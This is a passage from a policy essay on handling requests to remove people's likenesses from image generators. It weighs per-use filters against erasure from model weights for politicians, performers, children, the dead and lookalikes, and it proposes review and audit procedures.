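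Politicians have the weakest claim to complete erasure. Voters need to be able to criticise them, and erasing politicians on request lets them block caricature as well as fraud. Politicians deserve the same protection from sexual and threatening pictures as everyone else, but a filter that checks the content of each picture can provide this and still allow satire.

Performers also earn money from their faces and voices. An actor might refuse an advertisement but accept a film role, so he needs to approve each use separately. Consent systems can allow this, but erasure makes it harder, because a company that has removed an actor from its model's weights has to put him back before it can offer a licensed version.

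A child can't give meaningful consent, and a parent may share photos that the child later regrets. So a service should block realistic edits of children's photos by default. OpenAI had this policy in March 2025 and also tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Erasure would be a poor way to protect a child, because the child's face may change a lot within a few years and need erasing again.

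Age filters also block some adults. On a test set of almost 4,000 pictures, OpenAI's classifier caught 97% of the realistic images of children, but 20% of the pictures it labelled as realistic children showed something else. The company had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults couldn't edit their own photos. Erring in that direction is probably right, but those adults should be able to appeal.

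The dead can't consent or object, and many are historical figures. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sora originally let users depict people such as Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. PC Gamer described one video in which Martin Luther King Jr. made monkey noises during his "I have a dream" speech. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* quotes a post in which Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, said such videos were not what her father would have wanted.

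In October 2025, after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, OpenAI paused videos of him and let other estates request the same. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but concluded that families should ultimately have control.

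Letting families have dead relatives erased gives them too much power over history. A dictator's grandchildren shouldn't be able to keep him out of a documentary reconstruction. It also gives too little protection to people who left no family or whose families have no lawyers. It would be fairer to block degrading pictures of any identifiable dead person, whether or not an estate complains. Families could have a stronger say over commercial use and over people who died recently, while the grief is fresh. Permanently erasing a historical figure from a model's weights seems hard to justify.

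### People who didn't ask for anything

Some lookalikes of an erased person would hardly mind if the erasure changed how the model drew them, and one who never wanted to appear in generated pictures might be pleased. But an actress who licenses her likeness could lose work if the model no longer draws her properly, and a private person who pays for a portrait service could get pictures of somebody else.

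A face filter can also harm lookalikes by blocking their pictures, but the user can see that a picture was blocked and complain, and the company can add an exception. If an edit to the weights changes how the model generates a lookalike's face, she may never find out why. This is another reason to prefer a filter when the company controls the service.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. A crude filter for the actor Paul Walker could stop a dentist called Paul Walker from using his own name in a prompt. The filter should therefore look for signs that the user means the actor.

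The person whose face becomes the replacement has a stronger claim than any lookalike does, because the developer chose to use her face. Developers should not use a real person's face this way without her informed consent, and it is hard to see why she would give it when an invented face would do.

Harm to a group is harder to notice. If the damage to a small ethnic minority builds up as predicted, no single erasure will give anyone much reason to complain, and a company that reviews requests one by one would approve them all. The company should test the group's remaining members after every batch. If the damage grew, the company could choose replacements from within the group or handle some requests with a filter instead. It shouldn't refuse the later requests, because that would make a person's protection depend on how many similar people had asked before her.

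### Who should decide when thousands of people ask?

Jang would let each person decide. This works well for a filter that affects little except pictures of the person who asked, but less well for erasure, because that person would also be deciding for lookalikes who don't know about the request. The company still has to use judgement if it keeps an opt-out list, because letting every public figure opt out is a decision about satire and news.

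Companies shouldn't decide alone either. They want to avoid bad publicity, so a famous estate is likely to get a quicker answer than a schoolteacher. The Muse Image and King cases both ended quickly after well-known people or organisations complained, and most people who object to a picture have no union or talent agency to speak for them.

A service should automatically grant a private person's request for a filter once it has verified her identity, because delay could hurt her and the company can easily reverse a mistake. Reviewers outside the company should decide politicians' requests to block all pictures of themselves and disputes about dead historical figures, under published rules that protect satire and news.

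Requests to change the weights could wait for the next scheduled update while the filter protects people. Before releasing that update, the company would test how the whole batch of edits affects lookalikes and small groups, and an outside auditor would check the results. People who believed an edit had damaged their likeness would need somewhere to complain. They would also need to know that the company had edited the model, so it should publish the number of people erased and the measured side effects, but not the names.
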